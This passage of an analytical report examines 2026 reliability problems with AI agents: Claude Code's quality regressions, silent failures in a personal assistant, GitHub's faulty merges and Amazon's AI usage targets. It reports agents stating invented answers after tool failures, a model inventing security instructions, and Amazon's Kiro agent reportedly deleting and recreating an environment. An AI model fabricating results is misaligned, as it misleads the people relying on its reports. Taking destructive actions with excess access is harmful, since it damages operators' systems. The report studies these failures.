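Anthropic believes that these cache misses explain the reports of allowances running out too quickly, but it gives no measurements. They can't explain all of the reports, and the bug probably made an existing problem worse. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) covered such complaints on 26 March, the day the bug shipped, and notes that a different caching bug had drained allowances less than a month before. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*, Anthropic's Lydia Hallie had attributed the problem mainly to tighter limits at busy times and to very long conversations.

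#### One developer's logs

The analysis by benvanik covers 234,760 tool calls on four software projects between 30 January and 1 April. It contains indicators of how carefully the agent worked:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

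The second period ended before the caching bug shipped, so the bug did not affect these figures. Interruptions then nearly doubled to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April.

The analysis's comparison of activity in February and March is unreliable. It reports that requests to the model rose 80-fold, from 1,498 to 119,341, while the developer typed about as many prompts in March (5,701) as in February (5,608). But the analysis attributes a five- to tenfold increase to a deliberate expansion, with many more agents running at once. The February request count also can't be complete, since it is lower than the number of prompts and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

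The indicators in the table are more credible because they don't depend on the total amount of work. However, reads per edit were already falling in mid-February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so something else must have contributed. One candidate is the developer's shift to new projects. Another is that, since early February, the newest model had set its own amount of reasoning for each task, a feature Cherny mentioned when Fortune (2026) covered the complaints on 14 April. The analysis also comes from a single dissatisfied customer, and Claude wrote it. InfoQ credits an audit with the same counts to Stella Laurenzo and says the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified.

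### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff all missed the caching bug. Many staff were running a different version from the public one. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

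The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Automated evaluations usually run a task from start to finish without a break that long. Such sessions are routine for some people, though Anthropic describes them as a corner case. In his blog post *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them on his own computer and estimated that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Even tests that cover every feature of a product can be a poor guide to how well it works if customers use it differently from how it was tested.

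The three changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Finding the cause of the caching bug took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises, so the practical value of this result is unclear.

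Anthropic credits its users with making the fixes possible, particularly those who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. The number of complaints alone had not been enough. Outside measurements were less helpful. Nolan reports that Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion, but the article doesn't explain how his team combined these into one figure. It also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50% of tasks, so these tests don't show a decline.

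Most information about the episode comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the episode was perceived. The company doesn't report how many sessions the bug affected or how far quality fell after the first two changes. Nolan writes that the company's early responses implied that users were largely to blame, and that many people suspected a shortage of computing power was the real reason for the changes. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. All three changes were meant to save time or tokens, so pressure on capacity may have made them more attractive without anyone intending to lower quality.

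People noticed the decline because they were watching the agent work. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in automated pipelines, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

### Twenty-two silent failures in one personal assistant

The personal assistant that invented a crisis at Hugging Face ran mostly unattended. Wu, who built and operates it, says it runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac. The jobs collect information, summarise it with language models and send the results through messaging apps. By June 2026, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks of its rules and configuration. The study covers the 22 silent failures between 9 April and 2 June that Wu fully investigated.

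Wu sorts the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | How it escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | Correct code met unexpected behaviour in the operating system or an app | 1 | A command missing from macOS made a protective program report every tool as unavailable |
| Wrong design assumptions | The code and its tests shared a false belief about the live system | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
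| Swallowed or diluted errors | Some part of the system dropped the error or removed its cause | 5 | The operator saw "502: Bad Gateway" when a free quota had run out |
| Fabrication | Plausible false content took the place of the error | 4 | The digest about a "platform crisis" |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | Someone skipped a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool failed unnoticed | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

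Wu reports silences of 13 hours to 60 days, as well as a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and noted this in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The underlying software reserved that filename, and any text in the file caused the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another component removed the acknowledgement before sending each message. For 13 hours, the model answered everything the user wrote but the user received nothing, so a count of generated replies would have looked normal.

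The 60-day failure affected backups to an external disk, because macOS denied scheduled programs access to it. Over several weeks, the operators tested and rejected six other explanations. The same restriction blocked their diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu has since made the tools report denied access separately from an empty result.

Wu found that how long a fault went unnoticed had little to do with how complex the code was. Simple faults lasted longest in places where no test ran, such as the gap between the list of jobs that should run and the schedule of jobs that did.

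A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu set aside half an hour a week for this reading, during which nobody is allowed to write code, and also set up a daily job in which a model criticises the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including a fabrication, but the job had two bugs, and the model once wrongly reported that text had been cut off.

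### Errors turned into plausible content

Fabrication is the most distinctive of the five classes because it depends on a system's ability to write. The "platform crisis" digest began with one malformed character in text from the web. The character cut short a request to a model, and the server rejected it with an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the channel the program used to collect results, so the program stored it as a finding from the user's notes. Another model call, meant to find themes across about 290 notes, received error messages and wrote the digest from them. The most important repair was a single operator that sent diagnostic messages to a different channel.

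Wu calls this behaviour fail-plausible. The result looked healthy to the user as well as the monitor, whereas in a gray failure the user can see a fault that the monitor misses.

The other three incidents in the class are less alike than its name suggests. In one, an automatic alert had ended up in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In another, the model read a list of research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. The list was accurate but wasn't labeled with its source. In the third, an ordinary script, not a model, produced the false output. After a model call failed, the script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had written it.

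#### Controlled tests

Experiments suggest that other agents share the problem seen in Wu's system. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one tool fail in one of nine ways. Across 2,100 runs, the share that ended in a wrong answer stated as fact ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

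The type of failure affected the fabrication rate more than the choice of model did. When the tool returned incomplete but believable data, agents fabricated in 38% of runs. When they got a "permission denied" error, they fabricated in 15% and honestly reported the problem in most of the others. Fabrications were concentrated in runs with little or no retrying, which is evidence against a possibility Kaynar and colleagues had considered, that agents invent answers after exhausting their retries. With incomplete or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, probably because nothing about the result looked like a failure.

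Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, isolated the effect of the error signal. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts available only from a tool, such as an account balance, and ensured that the tool never returned a usable value. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool's reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, usually because the model presented an invented or unusable value as the answer.

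The two studies seem to disagree about cut-off data, which caused the most fabrication in the first but only 3.5% dishonest answers in the second. The results probably differ because the gap was more visible in one than in the other. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so it was clearly missing. Half a sales table can still be added up, and the total doesn't show that rows are missing.

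A short instruction can prevent many bad answers. Sethi and colleagues required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Because every tool reply in their test was unusable, the result doesn't show how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a similar effect for agents that had already been warned about suspect data. Most still gave a number despite the warning, but allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%.

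Instructions are less useful when the model has no sign of a fault. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not fall for incomplete data. A second model that monitored the agents reduced it to 10.8% overall, but only from 38% to 32% for incomplete data. An answer calculated from half the rows is consistent with all the data the agent received, so comparing the two does not reveal that rows are missing.

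Kaynar and colleagues also removed the agents' written reasoning. The share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, because agents that would have admitted failure now gave wrong answers. Removing reasoning altogether is more drastic than anything Anthropic did to Claude Code, and none of the four agents was among the strongest models of late 2026. Still, the result shows that an evaluation can miss a serious change in how an agent fails if it counts only correct answers.

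### Checks that tested nothing

In Wu's system, 67 of the checks that stayed green were not running. The program that ran the checks read their code from a particular field in a configuration file, but these 67 kept their code in a field with another name. For each of them, the program ran an empty command, which can't fail, and recorded a pass. This went on for months before Wu discovered it by breaking a rule on purpose to test a new check and seeing that no alarm went off.

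An earlier fault had a similar effect. The check summary counted checks that returned "fail" but not those that crashed and returned "error", so it showed that every rule held even though many of the checks no longer worked. The number of passed checks is itself an activity metric, and in both cases it stayed high because checks had stopped working.

Even working checks may not cover the requirement that matters. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 cases in which code passed its tests but did not meet security requirements. The tasks came from security-focused collections, so the proportion is probably not typical of ordinary programming.

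Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the rule-checking layer, as it stood before they happened, could have caught them. It could not have fully prevented any of them, but it could have given partial warning of two. For 12 of the 15, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that, with the checks added after each incident, the layer would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

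Neither figure measures how well such checks work in general. The study includes only failures that got past the checks, so a prevention rate near zero was almost inevitable. The 87% is the operators' judgement of their new checks, not a count of repeat failures stopped. There is some evidence that automated checks outperform one-off repairs. After Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, an automated editing tool introduced the same fault into eight others two days later. None of the faults for which Wu set up an automatic scan of all the code had returned by the end of the study, but the follow-up lasted only weeks.

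Wu and Claude, which helped build the system, classified the incidents, and no independent person checked their work. Claude also co-wrote the incident reports, compiled the statistics and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu discloses all of this and has published the underlying records, so others can verify the counts and dispute the classification. Failures that nobody had noticed by June are missing from the counts, and they could have lasted longer than 60 days.

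### When success means a completed request

Standard monitoring misses many of these failures because it defines success as a completed network request. A reply that arrives in time with HTTP status code 200, the usual success code, therefore counts as a success whatever it contains. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) applies this point to gateways, programs that pass requests from applications to several model providers. It classifies failures by where they start and whether ordinary monitoring would detect them.

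| Where the failure starts | Failure | Detected by ordinary monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One slow operation freezes the whole gateway | Yes |
| Streaming of answers | The gateway merges the details of separate tool calls | No |
| Conversation records | Simultaneous requests overwrite each other's history | No |
| Model behaviour | No entry | – |
| Costs and limits | Agents all retry at the same moment | Yes |
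| Costs and limits | A count of active requests never goes down, so the gateway refuses new ones | Yes |

The overwriting failure happens when two requests each read the stored conversation, wait for the model and then save their own version. Whichever finishes last erases the other's addition. With five simultaneous sessions, the test system kept nearly all the information it should have, but with 100 it kept about 28%, even though every request returned the success code 200. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they were testing whether the model remembered earlier parts of each conversation. Testing with light traffic would not have revealed the fault, and heavier traffic would have made it worse without lowering the success rate.

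Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their catalogue can't establish this. It lists five failures, only two of them silent, and doesn't measure the damage each one caused. The overwriting failure occurred in their own test software, not in a commercial gateway. For the frozen gateway, the main text and the appendix describe different faults and cite different bug reports. The catalogue is more useful as a set of well-explained examples.

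Wu also tried classifying failures by location, but gave it up because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Classifying by mechanism makes it easier to find where else the fault might be, although location is more useful for deciding who should make a repair.

The row for model behaviour is probably empty because of how people investigate. Pandey and Singh accepted only failures with a known cause, and they found many complaints that a model had become worse but none that anyone had traced to a cause. Anthropic's account of Claude Code does trace such complaints to causes, but it wouldn't fill the row because the causes were a lowered setting, a mishandled conversation history and a badly chosen instruction, not a change in the model itself.

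## GitHub in 2026, with record agent activity and faulty merges that monitoring missed

GitHub stores the code of more than 600 million software projects. On 23 April 2026, during its busiest spring ever, it combined some customers' code changes incorrectly, so that new work undid earlier work. The faulty merges still counted as completed, and GitHub learned of the problem from customers.

A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit is a saved set of changes to those files. A developer or an agent proposes adding commits to the main branch, the project's official version, by opening a pull request, which other people can review and automated tests can check. Accepting the pull request merges its changes into the main branch. In busy repositories, a merge queue merges accepted pull requests in order, sometimes in groups.

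### Record activity

In an update on 28 April, GitHub gave the monthly peaks in the table's third column and attributed the growth mainly to agents, whose use had accelerated sharply since December. The later figures come from GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*. The earlier ones are based on heise online's *GitHub*, which covers the company's annual report for 2025.

| Per month | 2025 | Spring 2026 peak | August 2026 |
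|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 43 million | 90 million | about 130 million |
| Commits | about 83 million | 1.4 billion | about 2.9 billion |
| New repositories | about 10 million | 20 million | about 24 million |

Merged pull requests and new repositories roughly doubled between 2025 and the spring, while commits rose 17-fold. The two commit counts may not cover the same activity. The spring and August figures are easier to compare, and they show commits per merged pull request rising from about 16 to 22. Agents may be saving their work more often or making more failed attempts, and many commits never go through a pull request. It isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each of these contributed.

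In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. Actual growth had been much smaller, at about 3.5 times over two years, according to load figures that Gergely obtained from GitHub for *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers.

### How one pull request loads many systems

When an agent opens a pull request, GitHub stores the new commits, checks whether they conflict with the main branch and applies the repository's rules. It usually starts automated tests on GitHub Actions, its automation service. It also updates the search index, notifies reviewers and sends messages to outside programs, which may then request details from GitHub. If a test fails, the agent sends a correction and GitHub repeats much of this work, though the number of pull requests stays the same.

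These loads can multiply. As an invented example, suppose activity triples and the share of lookups that a cache can answer falls from 95% to 90%. The database then has to answer 10% of three times as many lookups, up from 5% of the original number, so its load is six times what it was. If slow replies cause callers to send each lookup 1.5 times on average, the load rises to nine times. A 3.5-fold increase in activity could therefore require far more than 3.5 times the capacity in some parts of the system.

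Retries made a GitHub outage worse on 17 August. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre failed to add capacity. According to ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements*, a fault in client software then made it retry repeatedly. Traffic to a service that handles authentication for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. Full recovery took nearly eight hours.

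Growth can also use up a limit unrelated to load. For nearly four hours on 6 May, almost every attempt to start a new comment thread on a pull request failed. A lookup table identified threads by 32-bit numbers, which allow at most about 4.3 billion values, and it had run out. GitHub had switched the main table to larger numbers but missed this one. Each new thread had reduced the margin by one, but processor use and latency would have given no warning.

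### Incident counts and uptime

GitHub publishes a monthly report on incidents that degraded its services. GitHub (2026) lists 24 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026, or four a month. From April to October 2026 there were 48, or almost seven a month. The latest count is from Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026), published in November. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* (2026), an outside tracker that started in April, gives much higher figures.

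| 2026 | Incidents in GitHub's monthly reports | Incidents in Pingoru's count | Hours with an open incident (Pingoru) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 27 | 19% |
| May | 9 | 22 | 5% |
| June | 6 | 24 | 8% |
| July | 8 | 27 | 6% |
| August | 5 | 27 | 10% |
| September | 2 | 14 | 6% |
| October | 8 | 25 | 7% |

Pingoru takes its data from GitHub's own status page but includes minor incidents, such as an outside company's AI model failing inside Copilot. The two counts don't always move together. August had fewer incidents than July in GitHub's reports, but incidents were open for almost twice as many hours.

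Uptime figures differ even more. Gergely cites a tracker that put GitHub's uptime at 85.51% over the 90 days to late April, so some part of GitHub had problems for about three and a half hours a day. For the first quarter of 2026, *GitHub SLA Tracker* calculated uptime of 99.3–99.9% for individual services. Much of the gap comes from how uptime is defined. If ten services each have 99% uptime and are never down at the same moment, all ten are up at once only 90% of the time. *GitHub SLA Tracker* also tries to count as downtime only the minutes when more than 5% of requests failed.

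The stricter figure is closer to the experience of people who depend on many services at once. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known developer, announced in April that he was moving his main project off GitHub. For a month he had marked in a journal each day an outage hurt his work, which was almost every day.

GitHub has also changed how it labels incidents. It used to classify every incident as at least a partial outage, but now has a milder category, "degraded performance", for services that work with some impairment. The new category describes small incidents more accurately, but it could also account for part of any fall in the number of outages.

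### The faulty merges of 23 April

The fault affected pull requests that went through the merge queue in groups of two or more with squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one. According to The Stack, a technology news site, GitHub meant to keep new code for an unreleased feature switched off with a feature flag, an internal on/off switch. The flag didn't cover all of the new code, so part of it ran for customers.

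The new code changed the starting point for merges. Git, the software that GitHub is built on, merges two versions of a file by comparing both with an earlier version they share. If only one side has changed a line since then, Git keeps the change. For example, a line might set a time limit of 30 seconds. The first pull request in a group raises it to 60, and the second changes something else, so its copy of the line still has 30.

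| | Starting point | Main branch after the first merge | Second pull request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct merge | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Faulty merge | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

With the correct starting point, the limit has changed only on the main branch, so the merge keeps that branch's value of 60. With the wrong starting point, the lower limit in the second pull request looks like an intentional change, and the merge undoes the first developer's work without reporting a conflict.

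GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), the log that the company kept during the incident, gives the period of faulty merges as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. GitHub became aware of the problem at 19:38, after a rise in customer support inquiries. It opened a public incident at 19:50 and had identified the cause by 19:58. GitHub thus took more than three and a half hours to learn of the problem, and then about 20 minutes to find its cause.

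GitHub's automated monitoring missed the fault because it checked for loss of availability, and the merge queue was available throughout. The queue accepted pull requests, merged them and reported success. Each completed merge raised the count of merged pull requests, even if it deleted earlier work.

Another fault began that afternoon at 16:03, two minutes before the first faulty merges, in the system that GitHub's services use to look up each other's addresses. GitHub opened an incident at 16:12 and had fixed the problem by 17:30. The fault disrupted about 5–7% of traffic and, unlike the faulty merges, produced errors and delays that monitoring could detect. GitHub's report for April includes it among ten incidents but omits the faulty merges, although it links to a separate update that describes them.

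The final count was 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. The original commits were all still stored, but the main branches were wrong and GitHub couldn't safely repair every repository automatically. Customers had to work out what was missing and restore it, in some cases by reverting the bad commit and reapplying the lost ones individually. An engineer at Zipline complained two days later that GitHub had given the company no help in identifying the damage. The repairs created new commits, which added to GitHub's activity figures.

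GitHub promised new tests that check the contents of merged code. Mergify, which sells a competing merge queue, describes a way to check past merges. Git can compute a short fingerprint of all the files in a version of a project. If the merged version's fingerprint differs from that of the version that passed the tests, something changed in between. Mergify has a commercial interest in GitHub's failure, but the check doesn't depend on anyone's judgement and would work for any number of merges.

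### How much agent traffic explains

Agent traffic explains much of the strain on GitHub, but the faulty merges came from a software error that could have occurred under light traffic. The two may be indirectly linked, because GitHub is rewriting many of its systems to cope with demand and admitted in August that its operational practices had not kept up with the pace of change. But GitHub didn't mention load when it explained the merge fault.

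The next serious incident, on 27 April, was an overload that GitHub did not blame on coding agents. Pages that rely on search showed no pull requests or issues, although the data was intact. GitHub first said the cause was likely a botnet, a network of computers under one attacker's control. The April report describes it as anonymous scraping (automated copying of web pages) from more than 600,000 internet addresses, designed to evade GitHub's rate limits. The scrapers produced 30% of the day's search traffic within four hours. If other searches were spread evenly over the day, total search traffic in those hours was about 3.6 times normal. The multiple was probably lower, because those hours overlapped with the American working day.

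GitHub's monitoring detected the drop in search results within six minutes but had not classified the increase in scraping as a risk. Engineers discovered that part of the problem only while trying to restore service.

According to GitHub's incident reports for July and August, 4 of the 13 incidents started with a service that was short of capacity, which gives a rough idea of how often load is the cause. Other causes included an expired certificate, a mistaken database command and failures at outside suppliers. But some of the worst outages were capacity failures. On 6 August, GitHub was running part of Actions so close to its limit that a routine software deployment, which briefly reduced capacity, started a failure lasting almost 11 hours.

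The August 17 outage was a capacity failure, and GitHub says that no code or configuration change caused it. ITPro reports, however, that an existing policy for adding capacity was misconfigured. It monitored the main program but not a helper program beside it, and the helper reached its limit first when traffic hit a new peak.

Gergely doubts that agents explain all of GitHub's trouble, because its competitors GitLab and Bitbucket presumably face similar growth and fail less often. He doesn't have their traffic figures, so the comparison is only suggestive. GitHub was also moving from its own data centres to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which makes failures more likely at any level of traffic.

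The number of pull requests from agents is uncertain too. Claw Times (2026) relays a figure of more than 17 million for March 2026, up from about 4 million the previous September. Even if all 17 million had been merged, they would make up less than a fifth of the 90 million pull requests merged in the peak month. But the figure is third-hand and may leave out agents that work through a developer's own account.

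### The dispute over 0.07%

Kyle Daigle, GitHub's chief operating officer, wrote that the fault affected 2,804 of more than 4 million pull requests merged on 23 April, or roughly 0.07%. GitHub later lowered the 2,804 figure to 2,092. Can Duruk, an engineer at Modal, one of the affected companies, accused Daigle of finding "a huge denominator to make the impact appear small".

Daigle's arithmetic is correct, and the figure answers a reasonable question, which is how likely the fault was to affect a pull request picked at random from that day's merges. Most customers could infer that their code was probably safe. But most of those 4 million merges were never at risk, because they took place before or after the fault or didn't use the merge queue with squash merging. The share rises as the denominator gets closer to the merges that were exposed:

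| Denominator | Pull requests | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| All merges on 23 April | over 4 million | 0.05% |
| Merges between 16:05 and 20:43, if spread evenly over the day | about 770,000 | 0.27% |
| Squash merges in groups of two or more, in the same period | not published | possibly close to 100% |

The last row matters most to a team that used this combination of features. GitHub says such merges "produced incorrect merge commits", which suggests that the fault affected most or all of them. The percentage also gives every merge equal weight, but an error in a main branch can affect everyone who builds on it. Gergely adds that corrupting customers' work is a more serious failure than a brief outage.

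As activity grows, a percentage like Daigle's shrinks even if the harm stays the same. A day with 2,092 faulty merges would have a fault rate of 0.15% at the 2025 average of 43 million merges a month, 0.07% at the spring peak, and 0.05% at August's rate. The lower percentage doesn't make anyone safer if the extra merges come from agents working in repositories that don't use the merge queue. A fixed limit of 0.07% would have allowed about 1,000 faulty merges a day in 2025 and about 3,000 in August 2026.

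Raw counts can mislead in the other direction, because a service that handles three times as many merges will probably have more faulty ones even if each merge is as safe as before. Measuring the share of faulty merges among only those exposed to the fault avoids both problems, but an operator often doesn't know which merges were exposed until it has found the cause.

The choice of denominator affects alarms as well as public statements. On 24 July, a database error stopped users from creating pull requests for 45 minutes. GitHub counted 113,930 failed attempts by 50,904 users, but the pull request service's average error rate was only 1.75%. That implies about 6.5 million total requests, most of them probably from people and programs reading existing pull requests.

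In August, GitHub began measuring failed merges, reviews and comments separately, because heavy reading could hide a failure in any of them. This wouldn't have helped detect the April fault, because the system hadn't recorded those merges as failures. GitHub also added customer support signals to its automated detection of serious incidents in August, which is more relevant to faults of that kind.

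## AI usage targets in software companies and the record on reliability

Employers encouraged some of the growth in AI activity during 2026 by setting targets for how many of their staff used AI tools, or by letting staff compare how many tokens they consumed. Amazon is the best-documented case. It set a usage target and found employees running pointless tasks to raise their scores. It also had several outages, though it disputes their connection with AI.

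Data from many software companies show output and production failures rising together as teams use more AI. But the most dramatic figure, a more than threefold rise in incidents per pull request, is much less reliable than it looks.

### Amazon's usage target and its outages

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. A developer who asks an AI tool one question a week counts towards such a target as much as one who works with an agent all day. Amazon also expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold, according to an internal document described by People Matters.

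#### The December 2025 disruption

In mid-December 2025, a system used by AWS customers went down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blames the disruption on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also calls the newspaper's report of a second AWS incident entirely false.

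The two accounts of the Cost Explorer incident can both be true. Someone gave Kiro more access than it should have had, and Kiro used that access to delete an important environment. Amazon points out that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any tool, or without one. That is a fair point about the access, but it doesn't explain why Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon has since required a second person's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

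#### The March 2026 outages

Amazon's retail website then had four high-severity incidents in one week, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The worst, on 5 March, lasted six hours and stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. At the time, Amazon attributed it to a software deployment. More than 22,000 people reported problems to an outage tracker (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

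Amazon discussed the incidents at an engineering meeting on 10 March. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes from a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months that caused widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully worked out safeguards. Roytburg, citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting.

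Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the underlying cause as a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, and says the Financial Times has corrected some of its claims.

AI could have contributed to the outages without writing any of the code involved. An agent can also do damage by running a command, as Kiro reportedly did in December, or by giving someone bad advice. But the deleted line doesn't prove that AI caused the outages, because drafts often contain guesses and whoever removed the line may have thought it was wrong. Neither Amazon nor the press reports how many severe incidents the website has in a normal week, so we can't tell whether they became more common as AI use grew.

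Accounts also differ on what Amazon changed afterwards. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing this rule. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the website's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. That could mean extra approvals for all risky changes, whether or not AI was involved.

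### Inflated token counts

In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon employees were running unnecessary AI tasks to raise their token counts, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Some used MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents that can sort email, post to Slack or deploy code. Amazon had begun tracking token consumption on internal leaderboards earlier in the year.

Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. But several employees worried that managers were watching the numbers anyway, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. A count can become a target without any formal reward if people believe their manager looks at it. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that a group of employees had informally built one of the leaderboards, KiroRank.

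Unsuccessful work can raise AI usage even when no one is trying to inflate it. An Amazon developer interviewed in *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026) said that she now mostly fixes what AI breaks, and described "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused".

#### Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by tokens used and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 24 million per employee per day. A person reading for eight hours without a break would read roughly 160,000. Much of the total is conversation text that agents resend with every request, so the figures don't prove that most of the work was useless.

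The repetition also makes the cost hard to estimate. Gergely calculates that the tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's prices, or about $15 per million tokens. Text read from a cache costs around a tenth of that, so the bill would have been closer to $90 million if nearly all the text had been cached. Gergely guesses that the bill was over $100 million after discounts.

Engineers at three companies told Gergely how they or their colleagues inflated their AI usage numbers. At Meta, people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, which was obvious from their prompts. A Microsoft engineer asked AI tools questions that the documentation already answered, prototyped features with no plan to build them, and used an agent for jobs that were quicker by hand. The engineer was fairly new and didn't want to be seen using too little AI.

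Salesforce employees had a widget on their screens that showed their own spending on AI tools and the minimum the company expected, which at one point was $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, another coding tool. Employees could also look up each other's spending, and many aimed to be slightly above average. If all employees aim for 5% more than last month's average, the average rises by 5% a month and by 80% in a year, even if nobody has more useful work to do. The sell program in the 2010 flash crash had a similar problem, because it set its pace by trading volume, which its own sales helped to create.

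The practice is well documented at these four companies. Employees at each of them described it, and Treadwell acknowledged that KiroRank had created extra costs. But nobody has published an estimate of how much of the companies' AI use was pointless, and a few interviews aren't enough to produce one.

There is much less evidence that inflated usage caused outages. One Meta developer told Gergely that some severe incidents seemed to come from careless AI-generated code, written by people who cared more about volume than quality, but this is one person's impression. At Amazon, nobody has publicly connected the needless tasks with the outages. The danger depends on what the agent can do. An agent with permission to deploy code can break a website, unlike one that only builds throwaway prototypes.

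#### The case for usage targets

Usage targets have defenders. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's situation unhealthy but told Roytburg that most people won't try something new without an incentive. May Habib, who runs the AI company Writer, acknowledges that staff can manipulate token counts and that some usage is worthless. According to Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026), she considers this acceptable because she believes her company must adopt AI to survive.

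Some arguments for heavy use are weaker. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times more productive as a result. But a company's best engineer may be unusually productive with or without AI, and someone who gets good results from a tool tends to use it more. Tom's Hardware quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, as saying he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

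A long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted more AI usage regardless of its effect on productivity, because records of people working with AI could help train Meta's next coding model. Gergely presents this as the engineer's theory, and no one at Meta has confirmed it.

### How companies changed course

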